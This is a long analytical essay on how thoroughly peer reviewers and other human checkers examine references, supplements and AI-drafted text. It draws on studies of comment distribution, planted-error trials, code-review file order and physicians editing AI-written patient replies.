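The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed the 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, but this was evidently not enough to make them look up references. The board also said the contents of the affected papers were "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might have described a real paper to an AI tool and asked it to format the reference.

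Other venues have been stricter. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. arXiv threatens authors who submit unchecked AI output with a one-year ban, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Journal policies vary more. Springer Nature told *Nature*'s journalists that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions don't depend on them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, started checking for fake references herself and in January 2026 rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions for containing them.

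The disagreement is mostly about whether a fake reference is a reason to distrust the rest of the paper. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post on the NeurIPS statement, raises this question directly. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because authors can copy a false entry from a database in good faith. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who found a paper in a dental journal that cited a garbled version of his own preprint, thinks papers with such references shouldn't be in the literature and compares them to a plane with missing bolts. The journal corrected the reference, and one of the paper's authors said the error hadn't affected the conclusions.

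Both positions can be reasonable, depending on what the reference is for. Citing a nonexistent paper in a background remark doesn't invalidate a proof, but in a literature review the cited works are the evidence. Naddaf and Quill describe a proposal by the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini to treat fabricated references as research misconduct when they serve as data in this way. Many policy papers and consultancy reports are closer to literature reviews than to proofs.

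A fabricated reference is also a reason to check the other references in the same paper. Most affected papers have only one or two fakes among many real references, but Zhao and colleagues found signs that AI tools had suggested some of the real ones too. Both the fake and the real references in these papers favoured authors who were already prominent. A search will find the real references, but the people citing them may not have read them.

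## Which sections of a manuscript do peer reviewers attend to?

The fabricated references suggest that many reviewers look up few or none of the entries in a reference list, but they are weak evidence of how reviewers treat the rest of a paper. Researchers can't watch thousands of reviewers read, so most have counted reviewers' comments on each part of the manuscript. Others have planted errors in manuscripts. Some software researchers have moved the same material to a different place to see whether reviewers still find the problems in it.

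### Where the comments fall

Qin and Zhang (2022), in *Which structure of academic articles do referees pay more attention to?*, used reports from *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, which publishes its referees' reports along with the original manuscripts. They chose 2,687 papers that had an introduction, methods, results and discussion, and matched them with 5,797 reports. A program searched each comment for a pointer to a place in the manuscript, such as "page 10, line 7" or "figure 5", and assigned the comment to the section it pointed to. If there was no pointer, the program used keywords. For example, it assigned comments containing "model" to the methods.

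On average, 21.3% of the comments on a paper were about the results and 19.3% about the methods, compared with 5.9% for the discussion and 4.2% for the introduction. These averages add up to 51%, so about half of the comments are not assigned to any of the four sections. Methods and results account for four-fifths of the comments that are. Qin and Zhang conclude that referees pay more attention to those two sections.

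Section length could explain the whole difference, and the study doesn't describe any adjustment for it. The papers it analyzed averaged 16 pages. If methods and results took up 13 of those pages and the introduction and discussion took up three, referees who commented on every page at the same rate would produce this pattern. That layout is plausible for a field with a lot of data to present. The keyword rule may also inflate the figure for methods. The word "model" came up 10 to 13 times per 100 comments on the other three sections, so it isn't a reliable sign that a referee was discussing the methods.

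At language-technology conferences, by contrast, reviewers were found to quote or cite lines from the introduction more often than from any other section with a standard name. *NLPeer* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022) reports this result for two sets of papers, using a program to find paragraphs that reviewers had quoted or identified by line number. The program found 1,100 such paragraphs out of 12,636 (9%) in one set and 600 out of 4,642 (13%) in the other. Reviewers didn't necessarily ignore the rest, because the program missed many references and reviewers often discuss a passage without saying where it is.

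Dycke and colleagues didn't adjust their section counts for length either, but they did train language models to predict which paragraphs reviewers would single out. In one of the two sets, the best model ranked a singled-out paragraph above an ordinary one 77% of the time. Ranking the paragraphs from longest to shortest did almost as well, at 76%. A long section will therefore tend to collect more comments than a short one, even if reviewers read both with equal care.

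### What the comments are about

Stephen (2022), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, sorted 1,430 peer review comments by topic. The comments came from reviewers and editors of 40 manuscripts in public health, psychology and research integrity. They split almost evenly between methodology (30.7%), theory (30.0%) and writing (29.2%). Most of the rest were praise.

About two-thirds of the methodological comments asked for more information, clarification or justification, and only 31 identified a problem with the methodology. Reviewers and editors made 58 comments about spelling, typos and omitted words. But all 40 manuscripts were eventually published, so the sample leaves out papers that journals rejected because of a serious flaw in the methods. Stephen also did the coding alone, and another person might have drawn the line between theory and methodology differently.

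The balance varies between fields. According to the earlier studies that Stephen reviews, biomedical referees concentrate on methods and writing, while social science referees are more concerned with theory. In one of these studies, the editors of a nursing journal rated 78–85% of its peer reviews adequate on methods, writing and the interpretation of results. But they rated 35% inadequate on the literature review and nearly half inadequate on the theoretical framework. The editors judged how well each review handled a topic instead of counting comments, so the length of the sections shouldn't have affected the ratings much. The ratings are therefore better evidence of reviewers neglecting the background than the comment counts are, at least in that journal.

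Stephen also compared the citations in each manuscript before and after review. Authors added or removed 1,059 citations, and 103 of those changes were responses to comments about missing background. Only 21 involved a mistake. Reviewers also made 69 suggestions of literature to read or cite, including at least 13 of their own publications. These reviewers, like the computing reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed, seem to have thought more about missing works than about whether the existing citations were right.

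Most citations are also in the sections that received few comments in Qin and Zhang's study:

| Section | Average share of comments (Qin and Zhang) | Share of citations (Stephen) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 4% | 46% |
| Methods | 19% | About 14% |
| Results | 21% | 6% |
| Discussion | 6% | 34% |

The two columns come from different fields, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a rate of comments per citation. But the contrast is large, and even the comments on introductions are mostly about things other than citations. In Qin and Zhang's data, the word "reference" came up only about nine times per 100 comments on introductions, and some of those comments were probably requests to cite more work.

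### Supplements

A supplement is material that a journal posts online beside an article, such as extra tables, a study protocol or raw data. It's the closest thing in academic publishing to the appendix of a long report. Chauvin and colleagues found that reviewers of clinical trials ranked evaluating the appendices 34th out of 36 tasks, and the reviewers' comments suggest that they do give appendices little attention.

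Flanagin, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Editorial Evaluation, Peer Review, and Publication of Research Papers*, examined submissions to *JAMA* and two related medical journals in 2016. The journals sent out 1,421 manuscripts with supplements for review, and reviewers commented on the supplements of 484 (34%). Of the 538 reviewers who did so, 155 made a substantive comment, 63 suggested moving material into the main paper, and 59 asked for more information. At most 11% of the supplements received a substantive comment, since some of the 155 comments may have been about the same manuscript.

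Supplements are often longer than the articles they accompany, so length can't explain this result. In *Role of supplementary material in biomedical journal articles*, Price, Schroter and colleagues mention articles of five to seven pages with more than 140 pages of supplementary data. Reviewers may have read some of the supplements they didn't comment on and found nothing to criticise. But presumably almost every manuscript gets at least one comment on its main text, so it would be surprising if two-thirds of the supplements needed none.

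Reviewers describe their own habits more favourably. Price and colleagues surveyed 1,142 reviewers for 17 journals from the *BMJ*'s publisher. About 60% said they routinely read additional tables and figures in full, but fewer than 36% said so for any other type of supplementary material. Between 8% and 16% said they ignored completed checklists, flow diagrams, interview transcripts and raw data.

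The survey and the *JAMA* figures could both be accurate. A reviewer can read all of an extra table without commenting on it or comparing its numbers with the main text. But only 17% of the reviewers contacted for the survey replied, and those who did may be more conscientious than average. The survey also asked about general habits, not particular manuscripts, which makes it easier to overstate them. The *JAMA* figures are more trustworthy on what reviewers contribute, though they don't measure how much reviewers read.

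Reviewers neglect supplements partly because of the instructions they receive. Price and colleagues note that some journals openly say they don't have supplements peer reviewed, yet almost half of surveyed authors expected reviewers to read all supplementary material routinely. Conferences often tell reviewers that reading the supplement is optional, according to *Ten simple rules for writing a peer review*.

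The main text may not lead reviewers to the supplement either. *Use and mis-use of supplementary material in science publications* describes a paper by Werren and colleagues whose main text mentioned only nine of its 25 supplementary figures and 17 of its 58 supplementary tables. A reviewer who looked up every item mentioned there would still have missed the other 57.

Readers are unlikely to catch what reviewers miss in a supplement. Flanagin and colleagues found that the median *JAMA* article received 10,918 views or downloads during the study period, while the median supplement received 37.

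### What reviewers find when the errors are known

A section might attract few comments because reviewers skip it or because it has few errors. To separate these explanations, we can add a term to the formula for escaped errors, in which *a* is the checking rate and *r* is the chance that a check works. If *w* is the probability that the reviewer mentions an error after finding it, the number of errors in the report is

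reported errors = *n* × *q* × *a* × *r* × *w*

Researchers who count comments on ordinary manuscripts don't know any of the five quantities. If they plant errors in a manuscript, they can measure *a* × *r* × *w* as the share of those errors that reviewers report.

In a trial described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers the same three papers in turn, each containing nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it made little difference. Reviewers reported a smaller share of the minor errors, with Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, giving averages of 0.85 to 1.09 per paper, or roughly 17% to 22%.

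An earlier *BMJ* experiment had similar results. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish, and 221 reviewers returned a report. They found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

In all three papers that Schroter and colleagues used in their trial, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. This is a flaw in how researchers assign patients to treatments, which papers normally describe in the methods section. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, which authors usually describe in the introduction and discussion.

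Baxt and colleagues found a similar weakness when they sent a fictitious trial report to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, also in 1998. The results did not support the conclusions, but 68% of the reviewers failed to notice. Catching this required comparing sections, and a reviewer who reads each section carefully on its own may never do that.

The trials with planted errors, like the reviewers' comments, therefore suggest that reviewers attend more to the methods than to the background. But the trials weren't designed to compare sections, and their errors differed in type as well as location. Experienced reviewers of clinical trials know to check the randomisation, and they might look for it wherever it was described. A fair test would put the same error in different sections for different reviewers.

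Reviewers miss a lot even in methods sections. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Many such deficiencies are omissions, so reviewers have to remember what should be there to notice them.

Reviewers may also check the earlier sections of a paper less carefully when they are pleased with its conclusion. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from an association of science editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between the treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored the methods higher in the positive version,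 although the methods were the same.

### Does a missing comment mean a missing check?

Reviewers don't write down everything they check. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a study of how programmers review code, lists several reasons why a file might receive no comments. The file may be correct, or the reviewer may have inspected it without saying so, overlooked it, or been too tired to look closely. The same reasons apply to a section of a manuscript.

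Planting errors rules out the first explanation, but reviewers may still notice a planted error and leave it out of the report. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment with eight errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments, but they never asked. She was sure many other reviewers had done the same. If so, the experiment measured how much reviewers bothered to write as well as how much they noticed.

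Reviewers may notice many more errors than they report. If those in the later *BMJ* trial mentioned only 60% of the major errors they noticed, they would have noticed about 48% of those in the first paper, although they reported 29%. Houghton also acknowledges that some reviewers recommended rejection before identifying every error, and most reviewers in that trial recommended rejection.

But early stopping can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers who didn't reject a paper had reason to list everything the authors needed to fix, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer errors than reviewers who rejected it. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. In the emergency medicine experiment, reviewers who asked for revisions reported about 30% of the major errors, while those who recommended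 rejection reported about 39%.

These comparisons also don't show that rejecting a paper makes reviewers more thorough, since noticing more errors is a good reason to reject it. Still, a reviewer who recommends publishing a trial without mentioning its biased randomisation has probably missed the problem. It's harder to know how much the reviewers who rejected it noticed, and Greenhalgh's objection applies mainly to them.

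### Does it matter where the material is?

Reference lists and appendices come at the end of a document, but reviewers also consider them less important and may find them dull, so we can't tell from manuscripts alone how much reviewers neglect them because of their position. Code review, in which a colleague checks a programmer's changes before they are added to a shared program, provides a better test. Websites such as GitHub show the changed files in alphabetical order, so a file's place in the list has little to do with its importance.

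In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 sets of proposed changes from 138 projects on GitHub. Files near the top of the list received more comments than those further down. The difference remained after the team accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The last control matters because test files tend to come late in the alphabet and receive fewer comments.

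The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed the same five files, all of similar length. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that left out one group of customers | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
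| A missing instruction that led to the wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller difference for the shipping bug could well be. Across the two bugs, participants caught 60 of 106 when the bug was in the first file and 42 of 106 when it was in the last. Position seems to matter, but two bugs are too few to show how much it matters in general or why it affected one bug more than the other.

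In this experiment, Fregnan and colleagues found that the odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file, and they found no significant effect for the other bug. Rahman and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file, which is a quotation error by the standards of the citation audits.

Fregnan and colleagues also measured attention without relying on comments, using software that recorded which files were visible on the screen. On average, the first file was visible for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Time on screen doesn't prove that someone was reading. Eye-tracking would be more precise, but the eye-tracking studies the team reviews followed programmers reading code, not referees reading manuscripts. Participants seemed largely unaware of the effect of position. About three-quarters said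 the position of the bugs hadn't influenced whether they found them, so asking reviewers whether they gave every part of a document equal attention may not be very informative.

A review of five short files is brief, and reviewers probably pay less attention to each file in longer reviews. Rahman and colleagues analysed 330,343 sets of changes and found that each additional file reduced the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from five files to 20 would cut the odds by roughly three-quarters.

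The effect on the finished software looks much smaller. Programmers later fixed bugs involving 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in 30th. This is a crude measure, because a file can be part of a bug fix for reasons the original reviewer couldn't have foreseen. A manuscript also differs from an alphabetical list of files, since its authors choose the order and its readers often skip around.

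Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. A reviewer's comments on one part of a document are therefore weak evidence that the part is now free of errors. The finding doesn't show that the comments were useless, because complicated files probably attract more comments and contain more bugs to begin with.

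## Can error rates in print be turned into an estimate of attention?

Reviewers' comments are an incomplete record of what they check, but published error rates alone can't be used to estimate the rest. A published error rate depends on how many errors the authors made as well as on how many disappeared during review. About one quotation in six in medical journals is wrong, but the audits that found this measured neither number, so they don't show that reviewers checked few quotations.

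Call the share of submitted errors that are gone by publication the *removal rate*. If authors correct a wrong quotation and leave it in the paper, then

published error rate = submitted error rate × (1 − removal rate)

The error rate in print can't by itself determine both the error rate at submission and the share of errors that reviewers caught. The table shows what the pooled rate of 16.9% from Baethge and Jergas would imply for different error rates at submission. The last column covers the case in which authors delete wrong quotations, which also reduces the total number of quotations.

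| Quotations wrong at submission | Removal rate if authors correct them | Removal rate if authors delete them |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 15.5% | 18.7% |
| 25% | 32.4% | 39.0% |
| 50% | 66.2% | 79.7% |

Even if every submitted quotation had been wrong, corrections would have removed only 83% of the errors. The published rate therefore shows that corrections removed at most 83%, which is a very weak conclusion.

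The published error rate is itself uncertain. Suppose 25% of submitted quotations were wrong. The removal rate would be 42% using the 14.5% error rate that Mogull calculated, but 14% using the 21.5% from the audits that needed no correction for the number of quotations. Using the 25.4% from Jergas and Baethge, it would be slightly below zero, which would mean that review added errors.

There are more steps between the removal rate and the checking rate. A reviewer has to check the wrong quotation (*a*), the check has to expose the error (*r*), the reviewer has to mention it (*w*), and the author has to fix it. If *f* is the chance of that last step, then

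removal rate = *a* × *r* × *w* × *f*

In the 40 manuscripts that Stephen studied, authors made changes in response to 82% of the comments that called for a reply, so *f* might be about 0.82. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.8, both invented values. The corrections column in the first three rows of the table would then mean that reviewers checked about 1%, 34% or 71% of the wrong quotations. All three are consistent with the same 16.9% in print.

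### Other reasons for a high or low published rate

Comparing error rates between sections of the same papers doesn't by itself show which sections reviewers checked more carefully, because the rates may have differed before review. Suppose 20% of the quotations in introductions are wrong in print, and 10% of those in methods sections. Reviewers may have removed half the errors from the methods sections and none from the introductions. Or they may have removed none from either, and the authors were twice as careful when they wrote the methods.

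Authors seem to check some claims more carefully than others. Xu and colleagues asked 84 researchers how often they verify that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. Of these, 48 said every time and 14 said only for critical claims. If authors and reviewers both neglect the same dull passages, errors will be more common there, and the published rate won't show how much each group contributed.

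Checking a claim against the cited paper can also miss an error if the paper contains it too, as might have happened with the false hospital admission rate that Kraus traced. Partial corrections can also leave the published error rate unchanged, because an auditor will still count a quotation as wrong if a reviewer fixes only one of its two errors. Baethge and Jergas found five audits that counted multiple errors per quotation, and wrong quotations in those audits had 1.15 errors on average.

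Rejection can lower the published error rate without anyone checking a quotation. Imagine ten manuscripts with 100 quotations each. In five of them 10% of the quotations are wrong, and in the other five 30% are, so the overall rate is 20%. The journal rejects three manuscripts from the second group because their statistics are poor. The published rate is then 15.7%, which looks like a removal rate of 21%, even though the reviewers checked no quotations. The rejected manuscripts can still go to another journal with every error intact.

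The conference data from Sakai and colleagues have this problem. Across five conferences, the share of papers with a suspicious reference was 15% to 49% lower after review than among the submitted manuscripts that authors had made public. Rejection could account for the whole gap, and so could differences between authors who made their manuscripts public and those who didn't. The software may also have read the two sets of files differently.

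Revision has the opposite effect, because authors add citations after reviewers have read the manuscript. In Stephen's sample, 653 of about 2,700 citations in the published versions, or 24%, were new. Reviewers may see the additions in a later round, but they seem to look less closely by then. Reviewers made 28 comments per manuscript in the first round, 12 in the second and eight in the third.

Suppose 20% of quotations were wrong at submission, 20% of the later additions were also wrong, and nobody checked the additions. For 16.9% to be wrong in print, the error rate among the original quotations must have fallen to 15.9%. That is a removal rate of 20%, not 15.5%, so ignoring the additions makes reviewers look less effective than they were. Revision can also damage material that was fine before. Stephen cites a comparison by Carneiro and colleagues of bioRxiv preprints with their published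 versions, in which reporting quality declined in 27% of the pairs.

### Whose job is it?

Reviewers may not check references because they think someone else is responsible for them. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 86 of 94 respondents said authors were primarily responsible for verifying that references are authentic, and only three said reviewers were.

We know more about how often reviewers consult another outside source, the trial registry. Researchers are supposed to register a clinical trial publicly before it starts and state what they plan to measure. A reviewer can then compare the manuscript with the registry entry to see whether the researchers changed the main outcome after seeing the results. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 people who had reviewed a trial report in the previous two years,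 and 232 (34%) said they had examined the registry entry for the last trial they reviewed. Excluding 58 unusable answers raises the figure to 38%.

Only 50 of the 676 reviewers thought that peer reviewers should be responsible for checking that a trial was registered. Most thought the journal's managing editor or academic editor should do it. The most common reasons reviewers gave for not checking were that the manuscript had no registration number (34%) and that they lacked time (33%). Another 13 reviewers assumed the journal had already checked.

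The survey also gives a rough value for *w*, since 206 of the 232 reviewers who looked (89%) said they had mentioned discrepancies in their reviews. These figures are self-reported, and only about 38% of those invited gave usable answers. Mathieu and colleagues suspect their figures overstate how often reviewers use registries, because some of the sample came from leading journals, whose reviewers may know more about registration.

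Instructions also don't fully explain what reviewers check, because reviewers will do work that nobody asked for if they think it matters. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 5% of journals clearly asked reviewers to evaluate a trial's risk of bias, yet reviewers ranked it as their most important task. Reviewers ranked comparing the manuscript with the registry 32nd out of 36 tasks, and no journal in the sample clearly requested it.

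A low checking rate in journals may partly reflect how reviewers understand their job, and a manager who has to sign off a consultancy report may understand theirs differently.

### Comparing papers before and after review

The most direct solution is to audit the same papers as submitted and as published. An auditor would check every quotation in the submitted manuscripts and record whether each wrong one was later corrected, deleted or left alone. Quotations added after submission would need a separate count. The auditor would need the rejected manuscripts and the reviewers' reports to distinguish deliberate corrections from deletions that happened to remove an error.

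Nobody seems to have made this estimate for quotations. Stephen's study is the closest, but it tracked changes to citations, not their accuracy. Its preprints contained about 2,470 citations. If 17% of them were wrong, there were about 420 errors. Stephen attributed only 21 citation changes to correcting a mistake, which would mean that about 5% of the errors were removed.

Even this may be too generous, because the mistakes Stephen describes were bookkeeping errors, such as a work cited in the text but missing from the reference list. On the other hand, an author can fix a misquotation by rewording the claim and keeping the citation, and Stephen would have counted that citation as unchanged. Some of the 195 changes that authors made during extensive rewrites may also have been corrections. The 5% is therefore suggestive at best.

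Before-and-after comparisons have worked for other parts of a paper. Chauvin and colleagues describe a study by Hopewell and colleagues that checked whether trial reports explained how treatment allocation was concealed, that is, how the people enrolling patients were kept from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. More than half of the reports lacked this information, and peer review led authors to add it in only 10% of all reports. Peer review therefore filled fewer than a fifth of these gaps, in a section that reviewers supposedly read carefully.

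Stephen's data also help explain Zhao and colleagues' estimate that 14.7% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints were gone by publication. In Stephen's sample, authors removed 139 of 1,594 references (8.7%), often because a reviewer wanted a shorter paper. If biologists drop references at the same rate, more than half of the 14.7% would have disappeared without any checking, and deliberate checks would account for the removal of only about 7% of the fakes. This adjustment is rough because the two samples come from different fields and Stephen's is small.

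### Planted references, lookup logs and questionnaires

Researchers who plant errors don't need to know the error rate in submitted manuscripts, but in the trials described earlier they planted mainly methodological errors. A planted fake reference would be a better test of attention to references, because *r* is close to 1, so the share that reviewers report is roughly *a* × *w*. The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If 100 reviewers each received a manuscript with one fake reference and none of them reported it, the true reporting rate would probably be below 3%.

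AI tools already put fake references into papers, so experimenters don't need to plant them. A conference could run a reference checker on every submission, withhold the results from reviewers until they had filed their reports, and then count how many of the confirmed fakes they had mentioned. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of scanning one set of conference papers at about four cents per paper, though people would still have to confirm the flagged references by hand. The count would include rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so rejection wouldn't distort the result.

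A journal could also record which reference links reviewers click in the manuscript. The log would miss reviewers who search for titles elsewhere, and would count those who open a source and just close it. It would still be better evidence than a questionnaire, but there don't seem to be any such logs published.

That leaves reviewers' own reports, such as the seven in 30 who told Xu and colleagues that they checked references carefully. With such a small sample, the true share of careful checkers could be between about 12% and 41%. The figure also doesn't show how many references get checked, because someone who checks "carefully" may look up five entries out of 50. Some of the answers seem exaggerated. Most AI users in the survey said they verified even perfect-looking references from an AI tool, yet 41.5% of respondents admitted pasting in reference details from the internet without checking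 them.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

Biologists use capture–recapture to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a third of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. The same reasoning works for estimating how many errors a document contains when two people have reviewed it separately.

Suppose reviewer A finds six errors and reviewer B finds five, and two errors are on both lists. B found two of A's six, which suggests that B finds a third of all errors. If B's five are a third of the total, there are 15:

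estimated errors = (A's errors × B's errors) ÷ shared errors = (6 × 5) ÷ 2 = 15

Together they found nine different errors (6 + 5 − 2), so by this estimate they missed six. The estimate is sensitive to small changes when the numbers are this small. With one shared error, the estimated total would be 30 instead of 15, and with three it would be 10.

The method assumes that the two reviewers work independently and that each is as likely to find one error as another. Reviewers with different expertise violate the first assumption. If a statistician finds the statistical errors and a clinician the medical ones, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

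A shared blind spot makes it too low. Suppose the 15 errors are all in the main text, and there are 20 more in a reference list that neither reviewer opens. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 15 errors with six missed. In fact there are 35 and they missed 26. More generally, suppose a share *c* of all *N* errors is in the parts that both reviewers examine, where A finds a share *α* and B finds a share *β*. A then finds *cNα* errors, B finds *cNβ*, and they share *cNαβ*. The formula gives

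(*cNα* × *cNβ*) ÷ *cNαβ* = *cN*

The reviewers' skill cancels out, leaving the number of errors in the parts they examined. Adding more reviewers with the same habits wouldn't help.

Partial neglect causes the same problem. Suppose there are 20 errors in the text and 20 in the references, and two reviewers each find half of those in the text and 5% of those in the references. Each finds 11 errors on average and they share about five, so the estimate is 24 instead of 40. Estimating each region separately would solve this in theory, but each reviewer would find only about one error in the references and they would almost never find the same one, so the formula would usually require dividing by zero.

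Reviewers with different expertise do seem to overlook the same parts of a paper. Chauvin and colleagues split their respondents into clinicians, methodologists, people with both kinds of expertise, and others. Judging a study's importance ranked second among clinicians and 14th among methodologists, but all four groups gave the appendices and the format of the references the same low ranks. An editor who recruits reviewers with different backgrounds may get the methods checked better and still have nobody check the appendix.

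The fabricated references at NeurIPS fit this pattern, since Ansari says that three to five experts reviewed each paper. If four reviewers had each independently looked up a random fifth of the references, they would have missed 41% of the fakes. If all four had looked up the same fifth, they would have missed 80%. Without a count of the fakes that reviewers caught, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

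### How much attention do references get?

Fabricated references support a stronger conclusion than the 16.9% does, because a check almost always exposes them. The bioRxiv figures also provide the missing number from before review. They can be turned into an estimate of how many references a paper's reviewers looked up, but the answer depends on why 14.7% of the fakes disappeared:

| Assumption | References looked up by all reviewers together | By each reviewer, if three worked independently |
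|---|---|---|
| Authors would have dropped 8.7% of the fakes anyway | 7% | 2% |
| Reviewers caught every fake that disappeared | 15% | 5% |
| They also caught others, because 60% of catches led to rejection | 30% | 11% |

The last row allows for papers that were never published because a reviewer found the fake. The 60% comes from the survey by Xu and colleagues, in which 56 of 94 respondents said they would immediately reject a paper with several incorrect or fake references. It is probably too high here, since most affected papers have only one or two fakes. The true figure could be close to zero, because the authors may have removed all the missing references themselves.

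The reviewers of an accepted biology paper, taken together, probably look up between almost none and 30% of its references, and more likely less than 15%. These data don't support a stronger claim. The same upper limit applies to checking quotations, because anyone who had tried to check a quotation against one of these nonexistent references would have discovered that the reference was fake.

This assumes that Zhao and colleagues' estimate of survival is about right, that reviewers report the fakes they find, and that authors then remove them. If reviewers reported only 89% of the fakes they found, in line with the registry survey, the 30% would become about 33%. It also assumes that reviewers are no less likely to look up a fake reference than a real one. If fakes look odd, reviewers may be more likely to look them up, which would mean they check even fewer references overall than the table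 suggests. A much higher rate of rejection would raise the estimate. If nine in ten catches had led to rejection, reviewers could have looked up as many as 63% of the references, and the published papers would look the same.

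## Do people check AI-written text in the same way?

Peer reviewers look up few references and seldom comment on supplements, but someone approving an AI-written report has a different job. Peer reviewers only give advice, while the approver decides whether the report goes out, often against a deadline, and is responsible for it afterwards.

AI-written text also gives reviewers fewer clues about where to look. Human authors sometimes write vaguely about things they don't understand, which can alert a reviewer, but an AI system can describe a real study and an invented one equally fluently. Reviewers may still judge by the writing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies in which programmers judged AI-written code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed its tests, rather than by whether it was correct.

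AI systems also produce far more material. According to the same paper, OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) within two months of its release.

A peer reviewer can ask the authors about a doubtful claim, and most researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey held authors responsible for their references. An approver can question the AI system, but its answer also needs checking. Approvers who use the same system every day will have an opinion about how reliable it is, whereas a peer reviewer often knows little about an author's accuracy.

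Some of these differences should make people check less, but having sole responsibility for a draft might make them check more.

### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

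- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed they were safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

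For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unedited, and another four to eight edited it but didn't fix the error. Edits are therefore poor evidence that someone has checked a draft, much as comments are in peer review.

The physicians found about a third of the errors, close to the 29% to 33% of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers reported in the trial by Schroter and colleagues. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the result gives no reason to think that people are much worse at finding errors in AI-written text. To show that they are, Biro and colleagues would have needed a second group reviewing drafts by human colleagues.

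The messages were also short. The experiment tested whether physicians stayed vigilant from one message to the next, so we can't infer from it how they would divide their attention over a long report.

The experiment included only four errors, so it offers only weak evidence about omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

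### How often readers open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing data from 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI Overview, a generated summary with links to its sources. People clicked on one of those sources in only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

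The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links. They also collected the summaries in April, so some people may have seen a different version. More importantly, someone looking up a fact for personal use has no duty to verify it, so the figure shows how people treat sources by default. An approver might check sources more often.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 undergraduates a task closer to reviewing. The students asked nine chatbots questions and judged the accuracy of each answer. Nobody told them to use the references. They used ChatGPT's the most, hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. Both rates stayed below 25% for every chatbot. Most satisfaction scores were above four out of five.

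This was a small preliminary study, and the students had little at stake. Even so, 12% is no lower than the earlier estimate of 2% to 11% for individual reviewers of biology papers. People may neglect references about equally whether a person or an AI system supplied them.

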